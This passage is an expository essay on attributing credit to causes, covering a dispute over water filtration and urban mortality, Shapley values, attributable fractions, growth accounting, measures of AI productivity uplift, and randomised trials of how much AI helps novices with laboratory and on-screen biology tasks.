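Anderson and colleagues reanalyzed Cutler and Miller's data, changing one thing at a time, to find out why the two teams' results were so different. The table gives the estimated effect of filtration in log points after each change, with the earlier changes kept in place.

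| Change | Total deaths | Infant deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | −16 | −43 |
| Remove false zeros for Memphis | −13 | −37 |
| Correct the infant death counts | not applicable | −13 |
| Estimate population the same way in all years | −8 | not applicable |
| Correct the dates of filtration and chlorination | −4.3 | −3.8 |
| Switch to Anderson and colleagues' equation | −4.2 | −9.6 |

The largest change came from correcting the infant death counts, of which 79 out of 410 were wrong. For nine cities between 1910 and 1917, Cutler and Miller had combined figures for white and non-white residents by weighting each group by its share of the population. That works for death rates, but they had applied it to numbers of deaths. If a city is 60% white and 40% Black, with 100 infant deaths in the first group and 80 in the second, the weighted figure is 60 + 32 = 92, although 180 infants died.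 In Memphis and New Orleans, the recorded counts were about half the true ones. A false dip in some cities in some years can look like the effect of a new filtration plant, and city and year effects would not remove it.

### Cutler and Miller's reply

Cutler and Miller (2020), in *Comment on “Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts…”*, accepted the corrections for Memphis and for infant deaths, but not the changes to the population figures and dates. The corrections they accepted left both of their estimates at −13 log points. On their revised figures, filtration explains 38% of the fall in total deaths, which they described as not very different from their original 43%.

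Cutler and Miller disagree with Anderson and colleagues about how to estimate city populations between censuses. For 1910 to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau had published at the time, which assumed that each city was still growing as it had between 1900 and 1910. Anderson and colleagues instead drew a straight line between the 1910 and 1920 censuses. In most decades the choice would hardly matter, but Detroit was booming. The Bureau's method gives it slightly over 600,000 people in 1917 and a death rate of 1,894 per 100,000, while the straight line gives it more than 800,000 people and a rate of 1,405. Cutler and Miller reply, correctly, that neither method allows for the war or the 1918 influenza. But Anderson and colleagues have the better argument, because Cutler and Miller's series changes method after 1917, and that change alone makes Detroit's death rate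 seem to drop by about a quarter.

Cutler and Miller have better evidence for some of the dates, because they telephoned waterworks to check when filtration began, while Anderson and colleagues relied on historical articles. Philadelphia opened its filtration plants in stages from 1902 to 1909, and the largest opened last. Anderson and colleagues used 1906 as the city's start date. Cutler and Miller originally used 1908 and now think 1909 is best.

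The two sides also treat a plant's first year differently. If a plant opened in September, Cutler and Miller count the whole year as filtered, while Anderson and colleagues often count only the remaining months. With Anderson and colleagues' dates, counting part-years as whole years instead of fractions changes the estimate for total deaths from −9 to −15 log points and the estimate for infant deaths from −5 to −15. Fractions seem more accurate, but a new plant may take months or years to supply every district, so neither method measures how many people were drinking filtered water.

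Cutler and Miller ran their model with all 8,192 combinations of the two sets of dates, and every estimate for total deaths fell within the margin of error of their own estimate. This offers limited reassurance because, with only 13 cities, the margin is wide and also includes the estimate of −8 that results from changing the population figures.

Anderson, Charles and Rees (2019), in *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, a rejoinder to an earlier version of the comment, also tested the city trends. Removing the trends from Cutler and Miller's equation more than halved the estimated effect on total deaths, from 13.4 log points to 5.8. Including them means assuming that each city would have continued along its own trend without filtration, while leaving them out means assuming that all the cities would have moved in parallel. Nobody can observe which assumption is right.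 In their preferred estimates, filtration accounts for 8–14% of the fall in total deaths in the original 13 cities.

Cutler and Miller suggested that a small effect on infants should not be surprising, partly because breastfed babies drink little water. Anderson and colleagues answered that most mothers in Chicago did not rely on breast milk alone, and that American babies typically got a gruel of water and cow's milk. If so, infants should have been among the main beneficiaries of clean water, and the drop from −43 to −13 removes much of the evidence that it greatly improved their chances of survival.

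Neither side had changed its estimate much by the time the exchange appeared in a journal. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*, kept their estimate of 11–12% for infants, and Cutler and Miller (2022), in a comment published under the same title, kept their estimate of 38%. The 38% estimate depends on several debatable choices, and the one about population looks wrong. A share nearer 10% is easier to defend, although 25 cities are too few to settle the question.

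Both sides agree that filtration cut typhoid deaths by more than a third. But typhoid caused only about 46 of the 1,935 deaths per 100,000 people in Cutler and Miller's cities in 1900, so its near-disappearance by 1936 accounted for about 8% of the fall in total deaths.

### Five checks on a claim of credit

The disputes over medicine, food and water suggest five questions to ask when someone credits a change to one cause, such as a drug or AI. The answers can show that a new technology has received too much credit or too little.

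1. Did the change begin before the cause was available? In Cutler and Miller's cities, the death rate from tuberculosis fell by 67% between 1900 and 1936, before anyone had discovered streptomycin. The drug deserves no credit for that. But an early start does not mean that a later cause did nothing: Dutch tuberculosis deaths were already falling before antibiotics, and then fell much faster.

2. Did the counting change? Detroit's death rate in 1917 depends on who estimated its population. Poor records can also hide a real change. Mackenbach points out that many Dutch deaths recorded as "convulsions" were of children with fevers, so the official categories understate how much of the decline came from infections, and perhaps how much medicine contributed.

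3. Is a cause getting credit merely for what is left over? McKeown's case for better food rested largely on elimination. Anderson and colleagues also suspect that living conditions and nutrition explain much of what filtration does not, but in a summary for the Cato Institute they call this an educated guess. The new technology can be the favoured remainder too, if an analyst rules out a few older causes and assigns it the rest.

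4. Do the causes work only together? When doctors gave streptomycin alone, resistance appeared in 70% of cases within 120 days. When they added a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, it appeared in at most 9%, according to Kerantzas and Jacobs (2017), in *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis*. Bacteria that survive one drug by a chance mutation are unlikely to survive the other as well. Water and sewers may also need each other. In a study of 60 Massachusetts towns and cities that Anderson and colleagues cite, Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin found that clean water and sewers in combination accounted for nearly half of the fall in infant deaths between 1880 and 1920. Nearly all of Anderson and colleagues' 25 cities already had sewers by the early 1900s, so their small estimate for filtration says little about what the two systems achieved together.

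5. Does the result survive other periods, data and models? Filtration's share of the fall in total deaths went from 43% to somewhere between 8% and 38%, depending on the cities, population figures, dates and trends. Its effect on typhoid hardly moved: Cutler and Miller put it at 37%, and Anderson and colleagues, with nearly twice as many cities, put it at 36%.

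## Why shares of credit may not add up

Suppose AI alone would add 20 units to a laboratory's yearly output, extra computing power alone would add 30, and the two together would add 80. The laboratory gets both. These figures do not determine how much of the 80 is due to AI. An analyst who adds AI first credits it with 20 units, while one who adds it after computing credits it with 50, the increase from 30 to 80.

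The difference comes from 30 units that appear only when the laboratory has both the AI and the new computers, perhaps because the AI designs simulations that the old computers could not run. The earlier check for causes that work only together, as streptomycin and its partner drug partly did, tests for units like these.

| Way of counting | AI | Computing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 20 | 30 | 50 |
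| AI first, then computing | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Computing first, then AI | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Average of the two orders | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Loss from removing each one | 50 | 60 | 110 |

The fourth row follows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member gets the average of what they add across every order in which the group could have formed. Here the rule splits the 30 joint units equally, so AI gets 35 units and computing gets 45.

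Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved that the Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, members with identical roles get equal shares, and a member's share never falls if what it adds to every possible group rises or stays the same. These conditions are sensible for dividing a prize, but they are a convention, and no experiment could show that AI actually produced 15 of the 30 joint units.

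The result also depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the extra computing consists of new chips and a new power supply, each useless without the other. If the analyst lists them separately, there are three causes and six possible orders. AI adds 20 units in four of those orders and 50 in the other two, so its average falls from 35 to 30, although nothing in the laboratory has changed.

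In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used Shapley's rule to divide credit for the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023. They credited 60–95% to larger models and more data, which require more computing power, and 5–40% to better algorithms. The split depends on which two models they compare. Algorithms get about 41% of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but 5% for the improvement from an early transformer from 2018 (the design behind today's language models) to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019.

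Some of the credit given to algorithms may belong jointly to algorithms and computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. Both help more as computing power grows, so researchers with the new algorithms and the old computers would have gained much less.

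### Attributable fractions above 100%

Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem when studying the causes of disease. They define the attributable fraction as the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without a particular exposure, such as smoking.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, give an example with invented rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 among people who neither smoke nor drink alcohol, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%.

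On the simplest reading, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 3 required only smoking, 2 required only drinking, and 6 required both. Avoiding either habit would have prevented those 6, so they count towards both fractions. With more causes, the same case can count many times, so the sum has no upper limit.

Both fractions are correct. The mistake is to subtract either from 100% and treat the remainder as the most that any other cause could explain. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left much less than 40% to explain. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because one case of cancer can require both asbestos and cigarettes. (The 40% may still have been too high, but this argument does not prove it.) Similarly,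 a field that would lose 70% of its recent gain without its new instruments might also lose more than 30% without AI.

A comparison can also hide a cause that every group shares. Rothman and Greenland describe a breed of fowl that develops yellow legs only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in only one and concludes that the trait is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and feeds some birds white corn, concludes that the cause is diet. Someone comparing laboratories that have the same AI but different computers would likewise give the computers all the credit.

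Epidemiologists can make the fractions add up by using Shapley's method, which averages each risk factor's contribution over the possible orders of removing the factors. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, applied this to ten risk factors for stroke, using a random sample of 10,000 of the 3.6 million possible orders. They estimated that the ten factors together accounted for 88.6% of strokes, including 23.0 points for high blood pressure and 19.5 for physical inactivity. Inactivity got only 16.5 points when they ignored its indirect effects, such as raising blood pressure. An analyst dividing credit for scientific output must similarly choose whether AI's share includes the contribution of computers that a laboratory bought only because it had AI.

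The share also depends on how broadly the cause is defined. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, notes that anyone who counted being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer could report an attributable fraction of 100%. Counting search engines and spelling checkers as AI would similarly increase AI's share of scientific progress, but we would learn nothing more about the effect of chatbots.

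### What growth accounting leaves over

Economists who study growth usually measure the contributions of labour and capital, and then subtract them from the growth of output. In the standard formula, which Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, sets out, the part left over is:

residual = growth of output − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)

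Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, reports that the output of American private business grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1996, while labour grew by 1.4% and capital by 3.7%. If labour earns about two-thirds of income, the two inputs contributed about 2.2 percentage points of that growth, which leaves a residual of 1.2 points.

People often call this residual technical progress. It includes the effects of new technology and better organisation, but also measurement errors and the effects of anything the economist left out. Barro points out that the residual will be too large if workers become better educated but the economist counts them as the same labour as before. Griliches (1998) writes in *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint* that the economists who found large residuals in the 1950s were embarrassed by them, and that one of them, Moses Abramovitz, called the residual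 "a measure of our ignorance". They nonetheless attributed it to technical change and other gains in efficiency, which is a form of residual attribution.

Growth accounting handles small changes better than large ones. If output is proportional to two inputs multiplied together, raising each by 1% raises output by 2.01%, and the joint effect is only 0.01 points. Doubling both inputs raises output by 300%. Doubling either one alone would raise it by 100%, so the remaining 100 points come from doubling them together. AI is likely to create a large joint effect where it changes a task's cost by a factor of five or ten.

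Barro adds that growth accounting is most useful when the causes of growth in labour and capital are largely independent of the causes of technical change. With AI they aren't, because companies buy more chips when models improve. Growth accounting still attributes the chips' ordinary return to capital, even if nobody would have bought them without the better models.

### Three measures of one person's uplift

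Credit is also ambiguous when one person uses one tool, because the value of a faster task depends on what else the person does. METR therefore distinguishes three measures of uplift. For the engineer described earlier, AI halves the time a pull request takes. Uplift is then 33% on old tasks (those chosen before AI arrived), 50% on new tasks (those chosen afterwards) and 41% in value, if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests.

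The old tasks give the lowest figure because they leave out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made easier. The new tasks give the highest because they include work that the engineer would not have chosen without AI. Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living, since shoppers buy more of whatever has become cheaper.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove in *Formal Uplift* that, under certain conditions, value lies between the other two measures. The most important conditions are that people divide their time to get the most value and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value.

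If extra work is worth less and less, the second condition fails. Suppose that doubling all the engineer's work raises its value by only 41%. The uplift in value then falls to 19%, below the 33% on old tasks. The order still holds if we measure value by the time needed to produce it, because the engineer would need 41% more time without AI to produce work of the same value.

The first condition fails when people misjudge what AI can do. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up documents, and so spends six hours on them and two on pull requests. The engineer finishes six documents and four pull requests, which would have taken ten hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is 25% and uplift in value is 22%, both lower than the 33% on old tasks. METR notes other reasons why the order might reverse, including that people may use AI partly to learn about it and that there is no standard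 way to divide a day's work into tasks.

### Tasks worth doing only because they are cheap

Uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any amount. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) imagines using ChatGPT for five minutes a day to do literature reviews that would take eight hours without it. He would appear to do 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he suspects that AI mostly speeds up work he wouldn't otherwise do.

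Suppose a researcher would spend at most half an hour on a certain kind of review. When it took eight hours, he didn't do it. Now that it takes five minutes with AI, he gains 25 minutes' worth of value, but measuring the time saved on the new task gives 7 hours and 55 minutes. METR calls this a "Cadillac task". Cunningham and Whitfill argue that if someone wasn't doing a task before AI, that is evidence that its value was low relative to the time it took.

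Tasks that people take on only because of AI can still be valuable. A chemist may have skipped a calculation worth seven days of her time because it would have taken thirty. If AI cuts it to one day, she gains six days' worth of value, which is much less than the apparent saving of 29 days but still a lot. For this reason, a survey by METR (2026) asked about value separately from speed. The two are harder to separate in estimates from chatbot records, because the records contain only the tasks that people chose to bring to the chatbot.

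### How bottlenecks shrink a gain

Suppose AI makes a scientist five times faster at data analysis, which used to take 10% of her time, and every project needs the same mix of analysis and other work. A project that took 100 hours now takes 90 hours of other work and 2 of analysis, so she can finish about 8.7% more projects (100 ÷ 92 ≈ 1.087). Even instant analysis would raise her output by only 11%. In general, if AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor β, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/β).

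This is the smallest gain in Cunningham's model, which assumes that people divide their time sensibly. The gain is larger if she can do more analysis in place of other work. It also matters when someone measured the 10%, as his figures for a fivefold speed-up show:

| How the tasks combine | Gain if 10% was the time share before AI | Gain if 10% is the time share after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 8.7% | 40% |
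| Time shares stay constant | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Easy to substitute | 40% | 8.7% |

In the top right cell, the scientist now spends 10 hours in every 100 on analysis. That analysis would once have taken 50 hours, so the same work would have taken 140 hours in total. If a survey shows that people use AI for 10% of their working time, the gain could therefore be 8.7% or 40%, even if everyone agrees on the fivefold speed-up.

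Agrawal, McHale and Oettl are more optimistic about speeding up one part of research. In a 2025 draft chapter, also called *AI in Science*, they calculate a team's overall productivity by multiplying its productivity in four stages: finding a question, generating an idea, designing something to test and testing it. Doubling productivity in any one stage then doubles the total. This assumption is reasonable if AI helps chemists choose better molecules, because more of their tests will succeed. But output won't rise if AI only gives them more molecules of the same quality and the laboratory can test just 100 a year.

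### A higher level or faster growth

Whether AI raises output once or makes it grow faster depends partly on whether it improves the production of goods or of knowledge. Agrawal and his co-authors cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity across the economy by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Acemoglu left out the possibility that AI changes the process of science. They would regard a doubling of long-term growth from 2% to 4% a year as transformational. After ten years, output would be 21% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

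In their model, knowledge grows at a rate equal to the number of scientists times their research productivity. A lasting rise in research productivity therefore permanently raises the growth rate if nothing else changes. But they also cite Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity was falling in a range of fields.

Suppose research productivity falls by 5% a year, the number of scientists stays the same, and knowledge is growing by 2% a year. If AI then doubles research productivity, growth jumps to 4%, but productivity keeps falling by 5% a year, and after about 13 and a half years growth is back to 2%. Knowledge eventually levels off almost 50% above where it would have been without AI. This is a large one-off gain, though for a decade it looks like faster growth. To raise growth permanently in this example, AI would have to keep improving research productivity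 fast enough to offset the decline.

### Which number suits which decision

Dividing past credit is useful when people have to share something, such as a prize or patent royalties. Shapley's rule is a reasonable way to do this, although the parties could agree on another. But a cause's share of the credit is a poor guide to what would happen if that cause changed. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* (2026) models 11 barriers that can stop people from challenging an algorithm's decision. Shapley's rule assigns 11.0% of the responsibility to the largest barrier, a lack of legal knowledge. Yet removing any one barrier has almost no effect, because people still have to get past the other ten.

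A university considering a ban on AI needs to know what it would lose if it removed AI and kept everything else it now has. In the laboratory at the start of this section, that loss is 50 units, not 35. Levine advises specifying the intervention as well. If AI were taken away tomorrow, scientists who have never analysed data without it would probably be worse off in the first year than if they had never had it, because they would first have to learn the older methods.

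The order of adding causes is not arbitrary when someone must decide on them in sequence. *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* makes this point about public health programmes introduced one after another. If the laboratory is certain to get its new computers this year and is deciding whether to buy AI next year, the AI is worth 50 units. If the computers may never arrive, the AI might be worth only 20.

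To decide whether to buy more AI, a laboratory that already has both needs to estimate what the next purchase would add and compare that with what the same money would add if spent on computers or another technician. None of these figures provides that estimate. Losing its only AI system might reduce the laboratory's output by 50 units a year, while a second system might add nothing because its scientists are already waiting for test results.

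## Randomised trials of novices doing biology with AI

Governments and AI companies worry that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen, so several groups have tested how much it helps beginners with biology. By early 2025, models were outscoring specialists on written tests. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner with such a model could also do more in the laboratory.

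### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates. Active Site gave them all a four-hour lesson in using AI, then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off. Staff gave neither group technical help with the tasks.

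Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three "core" tasks as its main outcome. These were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the results did not know which group had produced them, as with the X-rays in the streptomycin trial. The team later changed a few rules, including the pass mark for virus production, but did so before learning who had been in which group.

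Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
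| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| RNA measurement (extra task) | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture, where the AI group succeeded more often and, on average, about six days sooner. The P value for the difference in success rates was 0.059, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in AI's favour about 6% of the time. The researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in AI's favour. A two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, would roughly double the P value.

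Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the cell culture rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This comparison is less trustworthy because AI might affect who keeps attending, which would reintroduce the selection effects that randomisation removes. The groups lost similar numbers of people, 13 and 12, so any distortion is probably small.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones.

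### Why the result fits both no effect and a sizeable one

So few people finished that chance could easily explain which group did better. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal (6.5% and 6.6%), and two more would have put it ahead. The interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have done anything from cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

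The researchers had expected much higher success rates and chose the size of the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. They later calculated that, with so few people in the internet group finishing, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The AI group's completion rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, with an interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This interval excludes the 21.6-point gain the researchers had planned for. AI may still have doubled a small chance of success, but it almost certainly did not enable a large share of these novices to finish the workflow in eight weeks.

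To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks together. It allowed for differences in participants' skill and pulled each task's estimate towards the average of the others. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The same model gave a multiplier of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks.

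On these estimates, a modest benefit is more likely than none. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, and it assumes the five tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform the estimates for the others. Quoting "1.4 times" without the interval would make the result look firmer than it is.

### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the completion rates before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

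| | Internet only | With AI | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 8 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 10 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

All three predicted gaps are larger than the 6.9 points at the top of the trial's interval, so the forecasters probably did expect too much of AI. They also expected too much of the novices. The virologists were furthest off on both rates, yet their medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 1.3, which is close to the pooled estimate. Their main mistake was to overrate beginners with or without AI. (This is a rough comparison, because the median forecaster for one rate need not be the median forecaster for the other.)

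The result changed forecasters' estimates of the risk only slightly. Their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 30 did not change their estimate.

Forecasters then predicted that 7% of an AI group would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Parry and colleagues point out that AI benchmark scores have tended to exceed such forecasts, so these may be too low. If the forecasts are right, a repeat of the same size would be unlikely to detect the change. A trial would need about 700 people in each group to have a 90% chance of distinguishing 11% from 6.6% with the same kind of test.

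### Larger gains on screen

A study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions and problems from eight biology benchmarks, some with AI and some with only the internet. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

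That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. This is still a large gain, and novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a virology problem for which the researchers gave participants the key scientific paper. On the other benchmarks, much of AI's value may have come from finding such information.

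Only part of this study was a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with technical backgrounds to do coding problems with or without AI. Another ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered all the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Alternation keeps differences in ability from distorting the comparison, but anything they learned from AI on one question could help them on the next one without it, which would make the measured effect too small. Ten people are also a small sample for claims about novices in general.

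The study also compared novices with experts and with AI models working alone. On a virology test, novices scored 0.277 out of 1 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts with only the internet scored 0.222. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had ample time.

Models alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 0.492 and assisted novices scored 0.253, so novices often missed correct answers that the AI could have given them. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211.

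### Two smaller sources of evidence

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a laboratory pilot before Active Site published its results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group had the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other had only the internet. Three people in the AI group and one in the internet-only group succeeded on their first attempt at a three-day task. After those who had failed tried again, the totals were four and three.

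If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. For the final totals, the figure is 50%. Experts also advised people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap by helping the group that needed it more. The pilot is compatible with a large benefit but provides very little evidence of one.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should not aim for statistical power, because people and laboratories vary too much. They recommend keeping detailed records of where each person succeeds or fails. In the Active Site trial, such records showed that AI users got further even when they did not finish. But ten participants are too few to rule out luck, however detailed the records, so a study of that size can suggest how AI helps but can't establish that it does.

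They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since an easy task leaves no room for improvement. The core workflow in the Active Site trial met that standard, but it was nearly as hard with AI, so only nine people succeeded and the comparison was weak. The cell culture task, which about half the internet group completed, was much more informative.

Amazon has since tested non-experts on planning, without any laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had specialists rate plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks without knowing who had used AI. They confirmed a material improvement only for radiological plans, not for biological ones. One of their two measures compares people's plans from a first day without AI with the same people's plans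 after a second day with it. Nobody spent a second day revising without AI, so this measure combines AI's effect with the benefit of another day's work. Their other measure compares separate groups, which avoids this problem.

### Why the bench and the screen disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the scale used to report the effect. In the Active Site trial, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the ratio would have been only 1.8. Expressed as an odds ratio, the cell culture result is also about 1.8, compared with 4.16 for the on-screen tasks. That gap is narrower than the one between 1.25 and 4.16, but still substantial.

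A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising. This fits with participants in both of Active Site's groups naming YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. It fits less well with the results for the separate tasks. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which experts had thought would depend heavily on tacit knowledge. AI users did slightly worse than the internet group at cloning, even though it involves a good deal of computer analysis.

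In the cloning task, the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials, so although people with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group, they did not get the requests right any sooner. AI users were ahead at every stage of the task except the last. Help with the early stages of a long task may therefore produce no extra successes if AI cannot help with a later stage.

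Novices' poor use of AI may help explain the Active Site trial's result. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. Heavier users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, but that comparison was not randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked for more help. Poor use can't be the whole explanation, because novices doing on-screen tasks also got less from the models than the models could deliver and still improved greatly.

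A more promising explanation is that novices in the laboratory have to come up with their own questions. They have to notice that something is wrong, describe it and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, and a novice can give one to a model without understanding it. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference as one reason why benchmarks may overstate how much AI helps novices. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but researchers could do so by giving some laboratory novices a set of expert-written questions to ask.

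If that explanation is right, trained biologists may gain more from AI in the lab than these novices did, because they know what to ask and can spot a bad answer. The trials of novices would then be a poor guide to AI's effect on working scientists.

### Randomisation and the moving baseline

Within a trial, randomisation largely cancels out background changes, such as the practice that all of Active Site's participants gained over the eight weeks.

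The effect of new AI models does not cancel out between the groups, because only the AI group could use them. METR counts four frontier models released during the trial. Active Site gave its AI group two new models: GPT-5 about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last few days. The result therefore mostly concerns models available in June 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026.

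Background trends can still mislead when someone compares trials from different years. Suppose a 2025 trial finds success rates of 55% without AI and 69% with it, and a repeat in 2027 finds 70% and 84%. AI's uplift is 14 points in both years. Both groups improved by 15 points between the trials, perhaps because laboratory kits became easier to use or search engines found better videos, so the AI group's improvement should not be credited to better models.

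A rising baseline can also hide progress in AI. If the second trial found 75% without AI and 84% with it, uplift would have fallen from 14 points to 9 even if the newer models gave much better advice. Someone concerned about misuse would still care about the 84%, since it is the share of novices who can now do the task. The 9 points measure how much that share would fall if people lost access to AI.

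Users also change. Beginners in 2027 will probably have spent years asking chatbots for help, and may get more out of the same model than beginners did in 2025. Paskov and her co-authors interviewed trial researchers, and Kelly and colleagues, in their summary of those interviews, list shifting user baselines among the features of AI that strain the usual assumptions of a trial.

### Did the control groups see AI answers?

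Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, which could contaminate an internet-only group. Active Site blocked these summaries, along with chatbots, on participants' devices and on its network. In a survey at the end, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI to help them study. Excluding these four did not change any conclusions. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but contamination is unlikely to explain much of the trial's result.

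Zhang and colleagues relied more on participants' cooperation. They told the control group to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary, and they logged AI use on their own platform. They could not rule out that people used AI elsewhere, though they argue that hourly-paid staff had little reason to cheat. Any cheating would mean the true effect on these tasks was larger than they measured.

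Blocking AI summaries makes the comparison clearer but less realistic, because a beginner without a chatbot in 2026 would still see AI answers at the top of a search page. A trial that blocks them measures what AI adds to an internet without AI, while one that leaves them in measures what a chatbot adds to the internet people have. Researchers who repeat a trial need to use the same baseline each time, or include both.

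### Separating better models from better novices

In the METR post, one of the researchers behind the Active Site trial proposes running similar trials about every six months. He points out that each trial measures a combination of what a model can do and how well people can use it. Repeating the trial with only an internet group and a group using the newest models would show whether uplift had changed, but not whether the change came from the models or from people's ability to use them.

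A third group, using a model from the earlier trial, would help to separate them. The success rates below are invented and assume that the task stays the same.

| Group | 2025 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 55% | 60% |
| 2025 model | 69% | 78% |
| 2027 model | – | 88% |

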